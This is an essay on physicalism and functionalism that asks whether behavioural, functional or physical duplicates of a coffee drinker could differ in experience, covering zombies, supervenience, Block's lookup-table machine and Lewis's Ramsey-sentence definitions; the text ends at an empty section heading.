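# Physicalism, Functionalism and Whether Duplicates Can Differ in Experience

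## Duplicates, experience and kinds of possibility

Physicalists hold that everything, including experience, is physical or follows from the physical facts. Functionalists hold that what makes a state a pain, a belief or a taste is what it does in the creature that has it, whatever that creature is made of. Philosophers test both positions by imagining a duplicate of a conscious person and asking whether the duplicate's experience could differ from the original's or be missing altogether. The answer depends on what the duplicate copies and on what "could" means, so two people who seem to disagree may only be imagining different kinds of duplicate.

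### Experience and access

There is something it is like to drink black coffee, and something quite different it is like to stub a toe. Presumably there is nothing it is like to be a cup. Philosophers call this feature of a subject's states phenomenal consciousness, or simply experience. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) admits that he cannot define it without circularity, but he does not find this embarrassing, since one can offer rough synonyms and examples and hope they point to the right thing. The properties by which experiences differ in what they are like, such as the bitterness of the coffee, are called qualia. Some writers define qualia as properties that cannot be physical or functional, which makes their existence controversial. On the neutral usage, nobody need deny that qualia exist, and Block (1995), in *Qualia*, allows that they might turn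 out to be physiological states.

The word "consciousness" also covers what Block calls access consciousness. A state is access-conscious when its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block gives speech the least weight because he wants to count chimpanzees as having such states. The taste of coffee is normally conscious in both ways, since the drinker has the experience and can also report it or use it in deciding to buy a different brand. But experience seems possible without access. Someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill outside the window has been making a deafening noise for some time. On Block's description, that person experienced the noise all along and gained access to it only at noon. Another possible description is that before noon the brain registered the noise without any experience of it, and it is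 not obvious that the person's memory is good enough to settle the matter.

Block uses blindsight to construct a case of access without experience. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet they guess reliably whether a line there is vertical or horizontal when an experimenter makes them guess. Block needs a case in which the person can use the information unprompted, which these patients cannot do, so he imagines a "superblindsighter" who has learned to prompt himself. The thought that there is a horizontal line simply comes to him, without any visual experience. Block claims only that this case makes sense. No such patient seems to exist, and real blindsight is always degraded compared with sight.

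The distinction matters for duplicates because access is defined by what a state does. Any copy that reproduces the workings of a person's mind closely enough therefore has access consciousness by definition, but whether it has experience remains an open question.

### Three copies of a coffee drinker

Suppose Maria takes a sip of coffee, finds it bitter, says so and reaches for the sugar. Consider three copies of her.

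A behavioural duplicate has the same outputs and dispositions to behave as the original. It says "bitter" when Maria does. Like Maria, it would have spat the coffee out if someone had salted it, and it would have answered any question about the taste as she would. Its internal workings can be of any kind. For example, a team of operators might steer the body by radio, or a vast store of prepared responses might drive it.

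A functional duplicate (or functional isomorph) matches the original in how its internal states work as well as in its behaviour. When Maria tastes the coffee, she enters a state that makes her believe the drink is bitter, reminds her of a bad hotel breakfast and slightly lowers her mood, though much of this never shows in what she does. In her functional duplicate, some internal state does each of these jobs, with the same causes and the same effects on the other states. Philosophers call such a pattern of causes and effects a role, and the physical state that fills it in a given system the realizer. Maria's realizers are neurons, while the duplicate's might be silicon chips. How much the duplicate shares with Maria depends on the level of detail. At a coarse level, it needs only a state that taste triggers and that leads to beliefs and sugar-seeking. At a fine level, it needs a part for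 every neuron, passing on signals just as that neuron would. A system can match Maria at the coarse level and fail at the fine one, so calling something a functional duplicate is not very informative unless we specify the level.

A physical duplicate matches Maria in every physical respect, atom for atom, down to the state of her taste buds.

The physical duplicate is the strictest kind of copy. Under the same physical laws, it has all of Maria's internal causal organisation and therefore all of her behavioural dispositions. The silicon copy shares her organisation and behaviour but not her matter, and the remotely steered body shares only her behaviour. This ordering holds for functional roles that don't extend beyond the body. Some philosophers define a state's role partly by its links to things in the world, such as actual coffee. On that view, physical duplicates in different surroundings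 could differ in functional role.

A copy's experience might also differ from Maria's in two ways. The copy might have no experience at all when it sips its coffee. Or the coffee might taste to the copy the way strong tea tastes to Maria, even though the copy says "bitter", remembers the hotel and reaches for the sugar exactly as she does. The usual example of this second case involves colour. Things that two people both call "red" look to one of them the way things they both call "green" look to the other. When the copy is a functional duplicate, philosophers call missing experience "absent qualia" and systematically different experience "inverted qualia". An argument against absent qualia does not necessarily rule out inverted qualia, because the copy could have some experience without having the same experience as Maria.

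In the now standard sense, a zombie is a physical duplicate with no experience. Block uses the word more loosely, for a robot that is computationally identical to a person but whose silicon brain supports no experience, which is a case of absent qualia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* gives a reason for the stricter sense. Many physicalists accept that a merely behavioural or functional duplicate might lack qualia, so only a full physical duplicate without them would trouble physicalists in general.

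### What "could" means

A signal that travels faster than light is impossible given the actual laws of nature. Philosophers call this nomological impossibility, from the Greek for law. Most of them think the laws could have been different, and that under other laws a signal could have travelled faster than light. On this view, such a signal is metaphysically possible, which is a wider sense of "possible" that covers every way things could have been.

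Some things are impossible even in the wider sense. Water is H2O, and the philosopher Saul Kripke argued around 1970 that nothing could therefore have been water without being H2O. A clear drinkable liquid of some other composition might have filled the lakes, but it would have been a different substance that people mistook for water. Yet nobody could have discovered water's composition by reasoning alone, without chemistry. On the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, something is conceivable if and only if it cannot be ruled out a priori, that is, by reasoning without observation. By that test it is conceivable that water is not H2O, although (if Kripke is right) it is not metaphysically possible. Philosophers dispute how deep this gap between the conceivable and the possible goes, and much of the debate about zombies depends on it.

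Being conceivable is a stronger condition than seeming to make sense. A schoolchild who understands circles and fractions can suppose that a circle's circumference divided by its diameter is an exact fraction, and notice no contradiction. But Johann Lambert proved in the 1760s, by reasoning alone, that the ratio is not a fraction, so the supposition was never conceivable in the sense defined. Someone who finds no contradiction in the idea of a zombie may be right that there is none, or may have missed one as the schoolchild did.

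Whether a duplicate could differ from the original in experience can be asked in eighteen ways, since there are three kinds of duplicate, three senses of "could" and two ways for experience to differ. Some of the answers settle others. A physical duplicate is also a functional one, so if a physical duplicate could lack experience, a functional duplicate could too. It follows that if no functional duplicate can lack experience, zombies are impossible. Whatever the actual laws of nature permit is also metaphysically possible, but the converse does not hold.

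The eighteen are also not equally contested. Hardly anyone thinks that zombies could exist under the actual laws of nature, even among the philosophers who use them to argue against physicalism. David Chalmers, whose book *The Conscious Mind* (1996) made the zombie argument famous, holds that physical duplicates of conscious beings are conscious as a matter of natural law. He disagrees with physicalists about whether zombies could have existed under other laws. The dispute over whether functional duplicates can differ in experience has physicalists on both sides.

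### The main positions

The mind-body problem underlies these questions. It is the problem of how experience relates to the brain, and to a physical world that physics seems able to describe without mentioning experience.

Dualists answer that experience is something in addition to the physical. Descartes thought the mind was a separate, immaterial substance, whereas many recent dualists claim only that the brain has non-physical properties as well as physical ones.

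Physicalists deny any such addition. They hold that experience is physical, or that the physical fixes it with a necessity stronger than that of natural laws. The British philosopher Robert Kirk compares this to the relation between rock and mountains, as Hauser (2006) reports in *Zombies and Consciousness*, a review of Kirk's book of the same name. Once all the rock is in place, the mountains are there too, and it is incoherent to suppose the rock without the mountains. Physicalists think experience is related to the brain in some similar way, though nobody finds this as obvious as it is with mountains.

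Functionalists identify mental states by their causal roles. This view is compatible with physicalism, and most functionalists are physicalists. But a physicalist can instead hold that experience depends on the biological material of brains, and so reject functionalism.

Epiphenomenalists hold that physical events in the brain cause mental events, which cause nothing. On this view, the brain process that causes a person's pain also makes them wince, and the pain itself has no effect. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism*, people accept this view mostly because the alternatives look worse. Anyone who believes both that experience is non-physical and that every physical effect has a physical cause has no causal role left to give experience.

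Russellian monists start from Bertrand Russell's idea that physics describes only the structure of matter and what it does, not what matter is in itself. They suggest that this hidden nature makes up experience. Whether their view counts as physicalism depends on whether one calls the hidden nature physical.

### Where the empty duplicate came from

Descartes came close to the idea in 1637. In a passage from the *Discourse on Method*, translated by Massey in *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)*, he imagines machines made to look like human beings and gives two ways to tell them from people. Such a machine might cry out when someone touched it in a certain place, but it could never arrange words in enough different ways to answer whatever anyone said to it. It would also fail at some tasks, even if it did others well, because each action would need its own arrangement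 of parts, while reason can be used in every situation. Since he believed that no machine could even behave like a person, he had no reason to ask whether one that did might lack a mind.

By the nineteenth century physiologists had begun to explain behaviour through the nervous system, and from this the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley concluded that "we are conscious automata". Huxley (1874), in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, compared consciousness to the steam-whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the work of the engine without influencing it. Part of his evidence was a frog that still hopped and swam after losing the front of its brain. He also described a French sergeant with a brain injury from the Franco-Prussian war, who from time to time fell into a state in which he smoked, dressed and wrote letters but showed no sign of pain when a doctor ran pins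 into him. Huxley granted that nobody could prove whether the sergeant was conscious in this state. Nor was the sergeant then a duplicate of his waking self, since he drank vinegar as readily as water. The evidence shows at most that a good deal of behaviour can go on without consciousness, not that all of it can.

The same essay quotes at length a bolder thought from the Genevan naturalist Charles Bonnet, written in 1755. Bonnet held that God could make an automaton that copied all the external and internal actions of a man, even the bodily motions that give rise to ideas. If the automaton also had a soul that watched these motions and believed itself their author, it would be a man. Without the soul, it is very nearly the modern zombie.

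Huxley's account included consciousness. The English philosopher G. F. Stout asked in *Mind and Matter* (1931) what would happen without it. He argued that if epiphenomenalism were true, it ought to be credible that history would have run just the same without any experience, with human bodies still building bridges, writing books and "arguing about materialism". He thought this incredible and counted it against the theory. Broad (1931), reviewing the book in *Critical Notices*, put the argument in terms of the manuscript of *Hamlet*. On the epiphenomenalist view, a body wrote the play out from purely physical causes, and it is an inexplicable coincidence that thoughts fitting the words occurred at the same moment. This argument is about what is believable, and an epiphenomenalist can reply that laws of nature might tie the right thoughts to the right brain events.

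Philosophers in the 1970s treated as possible what Stout had offered as an absurdity, and used it against physicalism. In 1970 Keith Campbell described an "imitation man" whose brain states matched ours in their physical and chemical properties but who felt no pain and saw no colours. He used the example against the theory that experiences are identical with brain states. In two 1974 papers, Kirk called such creatures zombies and used them to argue against physicalism as a whole. He later recalled, in a passage that Hauser quotes, that the idea had converted him "from hard-nosed physicalist to zombie freak". His arguments for the possibility of zombies relied on much the same intuitions as the idea itself, and as Sepetyi (2021) recounts, they drew little notice until Chalmers revived the case in 1996. By then Kirk had changed his mind, and in *Zapping the Zombies* he argues that the idea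 is incoherent.

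## What physicalism commits one to about duplicates

Most physicalists have used supervenience to say that experience depends wholly on the physical, without claiming that physics contains a word for the taste of coffee. One set of properties supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. The American philosopher David Lewis, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism*, illustrated this with a picture made of dots on a grid. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of a dot or a blank at each point of the grid. Two such pictures cannot differ in symmetry unless they differ somewhere in their dots. Physicalists think experience depends on the physical world in roughly the way the symmetry depends on the dots.

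### From dots to minimal duplicates

One definition of physicalism compares whole possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On this definition, physicalism is true of our world if and only if every possible world physically identical to ours is identical to it in all respects.

"Possible" has to mean metaphysically possible here. If the definition covered only worlds that share our laws of nature, Chalmers could accept it even though he is a dualist, because he thinks those laws give Maria's physical duplicate the same experiences as Maria. A claim about only those worlds therefore fails to separate physicalists from dualists, as Roche points out in *Physicalism and Supervenience*.

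But the first definition also excludes too much. Imagine a world physically identical to ours but containing, in addition, a bit of pure experience that belongs to nobody and affects nothing. Philosophers call this epiphenomenal ectoplasm. This world differs from ours despite being physically identical, so if it is even possible, the definition makes physicalism false of our world. That is the wrong result, because physicalists deny that our world contains ectoplasm but need not deny that another world could.

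Frank Jackson repaired the definition by restricting it to minimal physical duplicates, which are worlds that match ours in every physical respect and contain nothing beyond what the match requires. Physicalism is then the claim that any minimal physical duplicate of our world is a duplicate of it in all respects. The ectoplasm world is not minimal, so it no longer counts against physicalism. Chalmers proposed a different repair, on which every physical duplicate of our world must contain at least everything that ours contains. Physicalism is then false only if some physical duplicate of our world lacks something ours contains. Jackson's version remains common, and in *The Conceivability Wars*, Cortesi (2026) still takes it as the target of the zombie argument.

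Two things match in every physical respect only if the same basic laws of physics govern them. In Roche's example, an object could have the same parts as a mousetrap, in the same arrangement, but never snap shut under different laws. Similarly, an atom-for-atom copy of Maria might well feel nothing in a world where neurons pass on no signals, and this would be consistent with physicalism.

The definition compares whole worlds, whereas most people who wonder about duplicates have a single person in mind. Usually this makes no difference, but Trenton Merricks has argued that things can match atom for atom and still differ in consciousness. Moran (2021) finds this argument plausible in *Living without microphysical supervenience*. If Maria lost her left little finger, her remaining atoms would make up a conscious person. While she still has the finger, those same atoms are arranged in much the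 same way, yet it seems odd to count them as a second conscious being alongside Maria. Even if Merricks is right, his argument doesn't refute physicalism about whole worlds, because the finger is present in only one of the two situations, which is a physical difference. To avoid such cases, we can suppose that Maria's physical duplicate has duplicate surroundings too.

### What God would have left to do

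In lectures he gave in 1970, Kripke imagined God first creating everything physical, including the firing of C-fibres, the nerve fibres that philosophers use as a stand-in for whatever happens in the nervous system when someone is in pain. Kripke thought God would then have to do something more to make the firing feel like pain, whereas a physicalist has to say that creating everything physical was enough.

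Suppose that God, after completing the physical world, still had a choice about whether anyone would feel anything. Then God could have stopped there, leaving a world with all of our physics, nothing extra and no experience. That world would be a minimal physical duplicate of ours that differs from it, so physicalism would be false by Jackson's definition. Physicalists must therefore hold that God had no such choice, and that a physical duplicate without experience is metaphysically impossible. It is not enough for them that zombies don't exist or that the laws of nature forbid them, because even one possible world of zombies, however remote, would refute physicalism about our world.

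The same reasoning ought to rule out a physical duplicate to whom coffee tastes the way strong tea tastes to Maria. Blumson and Tang show in *A note on the definition of physicalism* that Jackson's wording does not quite do this. Suppose that zombies are impossible but that colour experiences could have been swapped, red for green, with everything physical unchanged. Then every physical duplicate of our world must contain some colour experiences, but none has to contain the particular ones it does. Each therefore contains something that a physical duplicate does not need, so none is minimal. The claim that all minimal duplicates are full duplicates would then be true only because there are no minimal duplicates. Blumson and Tang fix this by adding the claim that our world has at least one minimal physical duplicate.

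### Dualists who agree about duplicates

Supervenience may be necessary for physicalism but not sufficient. A dualist could hold that experience is a separate, non-physical property, that basic laws connect it with the brain, and that these laws could not have been otherwise. On this view, sometimes called necessitation dualism, zombies are impossible and experience supervenes on the physical, just as the definition requires. Yet brain states and experiences would still be two things, neither consisting in the other, even though those brain states could not occur without the experiences.

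*Physicalism* (Tiehen 2018) draws a parallel with the ethics of G. E. Moore, who thought that goodness was a property outside the natural world, but also that two situations alike in every natural respect had to be equally good. Many philosophers conclude that a physicalist must be able to explain why the physical facts fix all the others, and they have looked for a closer relation than supervenience. Andrew Melnyk proposes that everything is either physical or realized by something physical, as a particular arrangement of wood and wire realizes a mousetrap. Others say that all facts hold in virtue of physical facts, a relation they call grounding. Tiehen doubts that grounding rules out Moore's view, because Moore could agree that an act is good in virtue of its natural features.

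We can see what follows for duplicates without settling which relation is best. If zombies are possible, physicalism is false. But showing that they are impossible would not establish physicalism, because a necessitation dualist gives the same answers as a physicalist about every physical duplicate.

### Physicalists who allow zombies

A few philosophers think physicalists can accept a physical duplicate that has no experience. In 2008 Stephan Leuenberger argued that physicalism is compatible with blockers. Blumson and Tang's example of a blocker is an angel whose spell stops anybody from feeling pain without changing anything physical. Leuenberger thinks the physical facts are enough for experience as long as nothing interferes. On his view, when we think we are imagining a zombie world, we are imagining one in which something non-physical prevents experience. Such a world contains more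 than the physical match requires, so it is not a minimal duplicate, and Jackson's definition permits it.

Many philosophers find this hard to accept, because a brain state that produces pain only when no angel prevents it does not seem to be all there is to pain. Blumson and Tang add a more technical reply. The definition must require that a minimal duplicate exist in order to exclude swapped colours, and this requirement also excludes blockers. If the angel's world is possible, then a world can match ours physically without containing our pains. The physical match therefore does not require the pains, so a minimal duplicate will lack them and will not be a full duplicate of our world.

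Leuenberger instead decides which worlds are minimal by ranking them by their fundamental facts, so that the angel's world contains all of ours plus the angel. Blumson and Tang object that this fails whether or not facts about experience are fundamental. If they are not, our world and the colour-swapped world have the same fundamental facts, and the ranking does not distinguish them even though they are different worlds. If they are, the angel's world lacks some of our fundamental facts and is no longer our world with an addition. Leuenberger could reply that the colour-swapped world is impossible. But a definition of physicalism should also give the right result on the supposition that physicalism is false, so I think this reply would leave his definition with a weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience Physicalism* treats the matter as open, and notes that Chalmers's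 version of the definition excludes blockers without further changes.

A more radical proposal is to drop supervenience altogether. Zhong (2021), in *Physicalism without supervenience*, notes that a cause need not guarantee its effect. Smoking, for example, can give someone cancer even though it might not have. Zhong argues that experience could likewise depend on the physical without the physical guaranteeing it, in which case the possibility of zombies would not threaten physicalism.

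In *Type-R physicalism*, Moorfoot (2024) develops a version of this. When Socrates looks at some flowers, it is a matter of chance, given his physical state, whether he has any experience of them. If he does, his physical state fully grounds the experience, and if he does not, he is a zombie. Moorfoot assigns the chances to persons, so Socrates does not alternate between having experiences and being a zombie. Nothing explains why the experience occurred rather than not, but Moorfoot thinks a physicalist can accept this, provided that whatever fixes the chances is physical.

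One worry about the chance view is that it is dualism under another name. Moorfoot quotes the philosopher Daniel Stoljar, who holds that any view worth calling physicalism must at least entail that the physical necessitates everything else, since otherwise nothing distinguishes it from standard dualism. Physicalism is also supposed to be a form of monism, on which everything is at bottom of one kind, and Alter and Howell (2022) argue in *Physicalism, supervenience, and monism* that monism itself requires supervenience. Moorfoot replies that physicalism is a cluster of ideas, and that a view can satisfy enough of them without necessitation. The disagreement is partly about the word "physicalism", but on the chance view, fixing all the physical facts would still leave the facts about experience unsettled, which is what most physicalists mean to deny. They continue to treat supervenience as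 the minimum, and the arguments about zombies mostly start from that assumption.

### Identity, and what reasoning could reveal

The simplest explanation of why the physical facts could not occur without the experience is that the experience is one of those facts. U. T. Place in 1956 and J. J. C. Smart in 1959 argued that sensations are brain processes, in the way that lightning is an electrical discharge. On this view, scientists who find that pain always goes with a certain brain process have found one thing, not two that occur together. Smart remarked that a thing can be correlated only with something else, as footprints can be with a burglar. He accepted the identity mainly because it is simpler, since it avoids extra laws that would only connect sensations to brains.

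The type identity theory equates each type of experience, such as pain, with a type of physical state, such as C-fibre firing. A weaker view says only that each particular pain is some physical event, and leaves open whether all pains have anything physical in common. Place and Smart thought the identity they proposed was contingent, meaning that it might have been otherwise. Kripke argued that a genuine identity of this sort could not have been otherwise. If he is right and pain is C-fibre firing, then any possible world with the firing also has the pain, so a physical duplicate of someone in pain must be in pain too. Kripke himself doubted the identity, because it seemed to him that the firing could occur without pain.

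Physicalists also disagree about whether reasoning alone could show that zombies are impossible. A priori physicalists think that a reasoner of unlimited intelligence who had a complete physical description of Maria and her cup, but had never tasted anything, could work out how the coffee tastes to her. They typically hold that for something to taste bitter is just for it to produce a state with certain causes and effects, and the description includes all the causes and effects. On this view, a zombie is contradictory in the same way as the schoolchild's circle. A posteriori physicalists think the reasoner could not work out the taste, so zombies are conceivable. But they hold that zombies are still impossible, because the physical facts necessitate the taste, as with water and H2O.

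Chalmers, in *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality*, calls a priori physicalism type-A materialism and a posteriori physicalism type-B materialism. The two positions agree about what a physical duplicate could be like but disagree about how we could know it, so they have to answer the zombie argument differently. The a priori physicalist has to find a hidden contradiction in the idea of a zombie, while the a posteriori physicalist has to resist the inference from what is conceivable to what is possible. Tiehen argues that the definition of physicalism should not decide between them, since physicalism is a claim about what the world is like, not about what anyone could know.

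### The causal argument

None of this yet gives a reason to be a physicalist. The most influential one starts from the fact that experiences seem to make things happen. Maria's coffee tastes bitter and she reaches for the sugar. Tiehen states the argument in a form inspired by David Papineau, with three premises:

- Mental causes: all mental events have physical effects.
- Causal closure: any physical event that has a cause at a given time has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
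- No systematic overdetermination: the physical effects of mental causes do not all have two separate, sufficient causes.

By the first premise, the taste helps to cause the movement of Maria's hand. By closure, something physical at the time of tasting, presumably activity in her brain, was already enough to cause it. If the taste were separate from that activity, the movement would have an extra cause it didn't need, and so would everything else people do because of an experience. The remaining premise is that our actions do not all have such extra causes. So the taste is the brain activity, or part of it. This conclusion is about the actual world, but if identities are necessary, as Kripke holds, it also rules out zombies, because the same brain activity could not occur without the taste.

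A dualist has to reject at least one premise, and rejecting any of them has a drawback. Epiphenomenalists reject mental causation, so they must say that the bitterness did not help cause Maria to reach for the sugar or to say that the coffee was bitter. Stout found this kind of consequence incredible.

A dualist who thinks the mind acts on the body has to give up closure instead, and accept that some events in the brain lack sufficient physical causes. Two kinds of evidence count against this view. First, moving something changes its energy or momentum, and a non-physical mind has neither to pass on, so it could apparently act only by breaking the conservation laws. Second, if minds did intervene in the physical world, we would expect to notice it in the human body, but physiologists have found no sign of it.

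I find the physiological evidence better than the argument from conservation, though it generalizes from what physiologists have managed to examine, and nobody has followed every ion through a working brain. One can reply to the argument from conservation that energy has to stay constant only in a system that nothing outside acts on, and whether the physical world is such a system is the point in dispute. Tiehen goes further and thinks that there are good reasons to believe in closure, but that they depend on already having reasons to believe in physicalism. That would make closure useless as a premise here.

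The last option is to accept overdetermination, in which the taste and the brain activity are each sufficient to move Maria's hand, just as either of two bullets fired at the same moment may be sufficient to kill a man. Two marksmen occasionally do this, but overdetermination would have to occur every time anyone acted on an experience. A dualist can reply that this is no coincidence, because laws of nature tie the taste to the brain activity. But the brain activity would have moved the hand without the taste, so it is doubtful whether the taste is as much of a cause as the dualist wanted.

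The argument is also a problem for the many physicalists who think that experiences depend on brain states without being identical to them, because it concludes that the two are identical. These physicalists usually answer that the taste and the brain activity do not compete as causes, because the taste is nothing over and above the brain activity. But Tiehen cites work by Stoljar and Christian List, who contend that dualists can borrow the most promising accounts of this kind. If dualists can do so, the causal argument loses much of its force against them.

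### A copy made of silicon

Physicalism does not settle whether the coffee tastes of anything to the copy of Maria that has silicon chips instead of neurons. Supervenience rules out a difference in experience without a physical difference, but Maria and this copy differ physically throughout. Similarly, two of Lewis's pictures with different dots may both be symmetrical, or only one may be. Everyone can agree that symmetry depends only on the dots and still have to find out which arrangements are symmetrical.

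An identity theorist who equates the taste of coffee with a type of activity in neurons will say the copy does not experience that taste. But another identity theorist might equate it with a broader physical type, perhaps a pattern of electrical activity, that chips and neurons could share. Functionalists will say the copy tastes what Maria tastes, because its states play the same causal roles. They can still be physicalists, since by Jackson's definition it is enough that the physical facts fix which states play which roles. Some physicalists think experience needs living tissue, and would expect the copy to feel nothing. Physicalism even allows that coffee tastes entirely different to the copy.

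These physicalists disagree about which physical differences matter to experience. Functionalists give the most general answer, that a difference in material matters only if it changes what the states do.

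## What functionalism commits one to about duplicates

Functionalism took shape in the 1960s as a reply to two theories that tried to explain the mind without a soul. Functionalists thought that behaviourism counted too many things as having minds and that the identity theory counted too few. Behaviourists identified mental states with dispositions to behave, so they had to say that every behavioural duplicate of Maria shares her mind. Identity theorists identified mental states with brain states, so they had to say that nothing with a different sort of brain could share Maria's mental states.

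### A machine that only looks things up

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of a behaviourist who takes "Amelia is thirsty" to mean roughly that Amelia will tend to drink if offered water. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out in 1957 that such translations fail, because a mental state leads to behaviour only in combination with other mental states. Gene may believe it is going to rain and still leave his umbrella at home, because he enjoys singing in the rain. Hilary Putnam later imagined perfect actors who feel pain but have no disposition to show it, and others who show every sign of pain without feeling it.

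Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, thinks these objections do not refute one behaviourist claim, that it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. He therefore describes a machine that would pass for intelligent without being so. Only finitely many conversations are short enough to type in an hour. Suppose a team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It can reply sensibly to anything, yet on Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking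 in advance.

Nobody could build the machine in our universe. On Block's figures, which he admits are arbitrary, there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. That makes 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because behaviourists were making a claim about the concept of intelligence. He also argues that the method extends beyond typing. A creature's senses need to distinguish only finitely many stimuli in a finite time, so programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence of them. A machine using that list could be a behavioural duplicate of Maria for as long as the list lasted.

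*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies to *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that behaviourists can agree that the machine lacks intelligence, because its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner processes. Either way, the machine isn't a functional duplicate of Maria. Her dislike of the coffee is a single state that affects what she says, what she orders next and what she later remembers. The machine has only its current place in the list, and each continuation is a separate recording, so no state in it plays the causal role of her dislike.

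### One role, many materials

The identity theory ties each kind of mental state to one kind of brain state. If pain is C-fibre firing, then nothing without C-fibres can be in pain, however similar its behaviour and internal organisation are to ours. Putnam and Jerry Fodor found this implausible. They thought that pain, like a carburettor, is defined by its role rather than its material. An object is a carburettor if it mixes fuel and air in an engine, whatever metal it is made of. On this view, different physical states could fill the same role in different creatures, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

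The fact that minds could be made of different materials is not enough for the argument. Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* that wood and glass can have the same temperature, and temperature is still a physical quantity, because their molecules can have the same average kinetic energy. An identity theorist might hope that brains and silicon chips also share some physical property. But Block finds it difficult to think of a physical property shared by all the possible fillers of a role and by nothing else.

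His example is a vending machine that sells Coke for ten cents. Its machine table lists what it does, given its current state and the coin inserted.

| | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel (5 cents) | Gives nothing, goes to S2 | Gives a Coke, goes to S1 |
| Dime (10 cents) | Gives a Coke, stays in S1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel, goes to S1 |

Suppose one manufacturer builds the machine out of brass, so that the first nickel pushes down a lever, and another uses electronics, so that the first nickel charges a capacitor. S2 is the lever being down in the brass machine and the capacitor being charged in the electronic one. These states have little in common physically, but both are S2, because being in S2 is just being in the second of two states that are related to each other, to coins and to Cokes as the table specifies.

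Every entry in the table has to be true of a machine, including entries that are never used. Otherwise almost anything would count as having the table. Block (1996), in *What is Functionalism?*, imagines someone shouting at a bucket of water and labelling the water's successive arrangements as the states of an automaton. The labels fit what happened, but it isn't true that the water would have gone into the right state if the person had shouted something else.

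Putnam proposed machine functionalism, the view that a far larger table, with probabilities in its entries, describes a mind, and that being in pain is being in one of the states the table lists. Brown, in *Functionalism and Sensations*, considers it one of the few philosophical theories to have been definitely refuted, and credits the refutation to a 1972 paper by Block and Fodor. One of their objections was that a machine is in only one of its table's states at a time, whereas a person can be in several mental states at once. Maria, for example, can taste bitterness while worrying about her train and believing that it is Tuesday.

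### Defining pain without mental words

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, gives a way to define many mental states together while keeping them distinct. His example is a detective explaining a murder to the guests in a country house. X was the victim's partner in the gold fields, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The guests have never heard these names, but they can follow the story because it describes what each person did. If they learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard respectively did these things, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. Lewis thinks that words such as "pain" get their meaning in the same way, from a theory about what the states do.

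The method works on any theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's article gives a deliberately simple theory of pain with four clauses. We replace each word for a mental state with a letter and leave the words for injuries and behaviour unchanged.

1. "Bodily injury tends to cause pain" becomes "bodily injury tends to cause x".
2. "Pain tends to produce a belief that the body is damaged and a wish for it to stop hurting" becomes "x tends to produce y and z".
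3. "Pain tends to produce anxiety" becomes "x tends to produce w".
4. "Pain tends to produce wincing or moaning" becomes "x tends to produce wincing or moaning".

We then join the clauses and assert that there are states x, y, z and w such that bodily injury tends to cause x, x tends to produce y, z and w, and x tends to produce wincing or moaning. This is the theory's Ramsey sentence, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. We can use it to define pain by saying that Maria is in pain if and only if there are four states related in this way and she is in the first of them. The definition mentions injury, wincing, moaning and causation, but no mental state by name.

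This theory leaves out too much to be true. For example, it doesn't distinguish the belief from the anxiety, because y, z and w appear in it only as things that x produces. Block makes a related objection to an even simpler theory, which a machine could satisfy with some artificial skin, a brow and a tape recording of "ouch". Lewis's own theory would contain everything that everyone knows about how mental states interact with one another, with stimuli and with behaviour. He allows a few of these platitudes to be false, as long as most are true.

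Functionalists disagree about which theory belongs in the Ramsey sentence. Analytic functionalists such as Lewis use common sense, because they want to capture what "pain" means. Psychofunctionalists such as Fodor use scientific psychology, and treat functionalism as a hypothesis about what pain is. Their theory can include states known only from experiments, such as the decay of a memory trace, and leave out common-sense states that lack scientific support.

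Analytic functionalists who think that physical states fill the functional roles are a priori physicalists, so they rule out zombies as inconceivable. A psychofunctionalist can instead be an a posteriori physicalist, who agrees that zombies are conceivable but denies that they are possible.

### Role and realizer

Suppose Maria burns her tongue on coffee, and C-fibre firing fills the role of pain in humans. Her pain might then be the firing itself, or it might be her having some state that fills the role.

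Role functionalists choose the second option. On their view, Maria and her silicon copy share the same property when both burn their tongues, just as the brass and electronic vending machines can both be in S2.

Realizer functionalists identify pain with the state that occupies the causal role, and use the role only to pick out that state. Lewis argues that pain is by definition whatever occupies a certain causal role, so if physiologists discover that a certain neural state occupies it, pain is that neural state. He thus reaches the identity theory from a functionalist account of the word "pain", without needing Smart's appeal to simplicity.

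One attraction of Lewis's view is that it lets pain cause things. If C-fibre firing is enough to make Maria wince, the further property of having some state that fills the pain role seems to play no part in causing the wince. Block gives the example of a bullfighter's cape. The cape is provocative, meaning it has some property, such as being red, that makes bulls angry. Its redness angers the bull, and its provocativeness doesn't seem to contribute. Role functionalists have to explain why pain doesn't similarly lack effects.

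Lewis treats "pain" like "the winning number", which refers to 17 in one lottery and 596 in another. On his view, "pain" refers to a neural state in human beings and may refer to a circuit state in robots, so he doesn't conclude that only creatures with C-fibres can be in pain. Kripke, by contrast, argued that "pain" refers to the same state in every possible world.

### Mad pain and Martian pain

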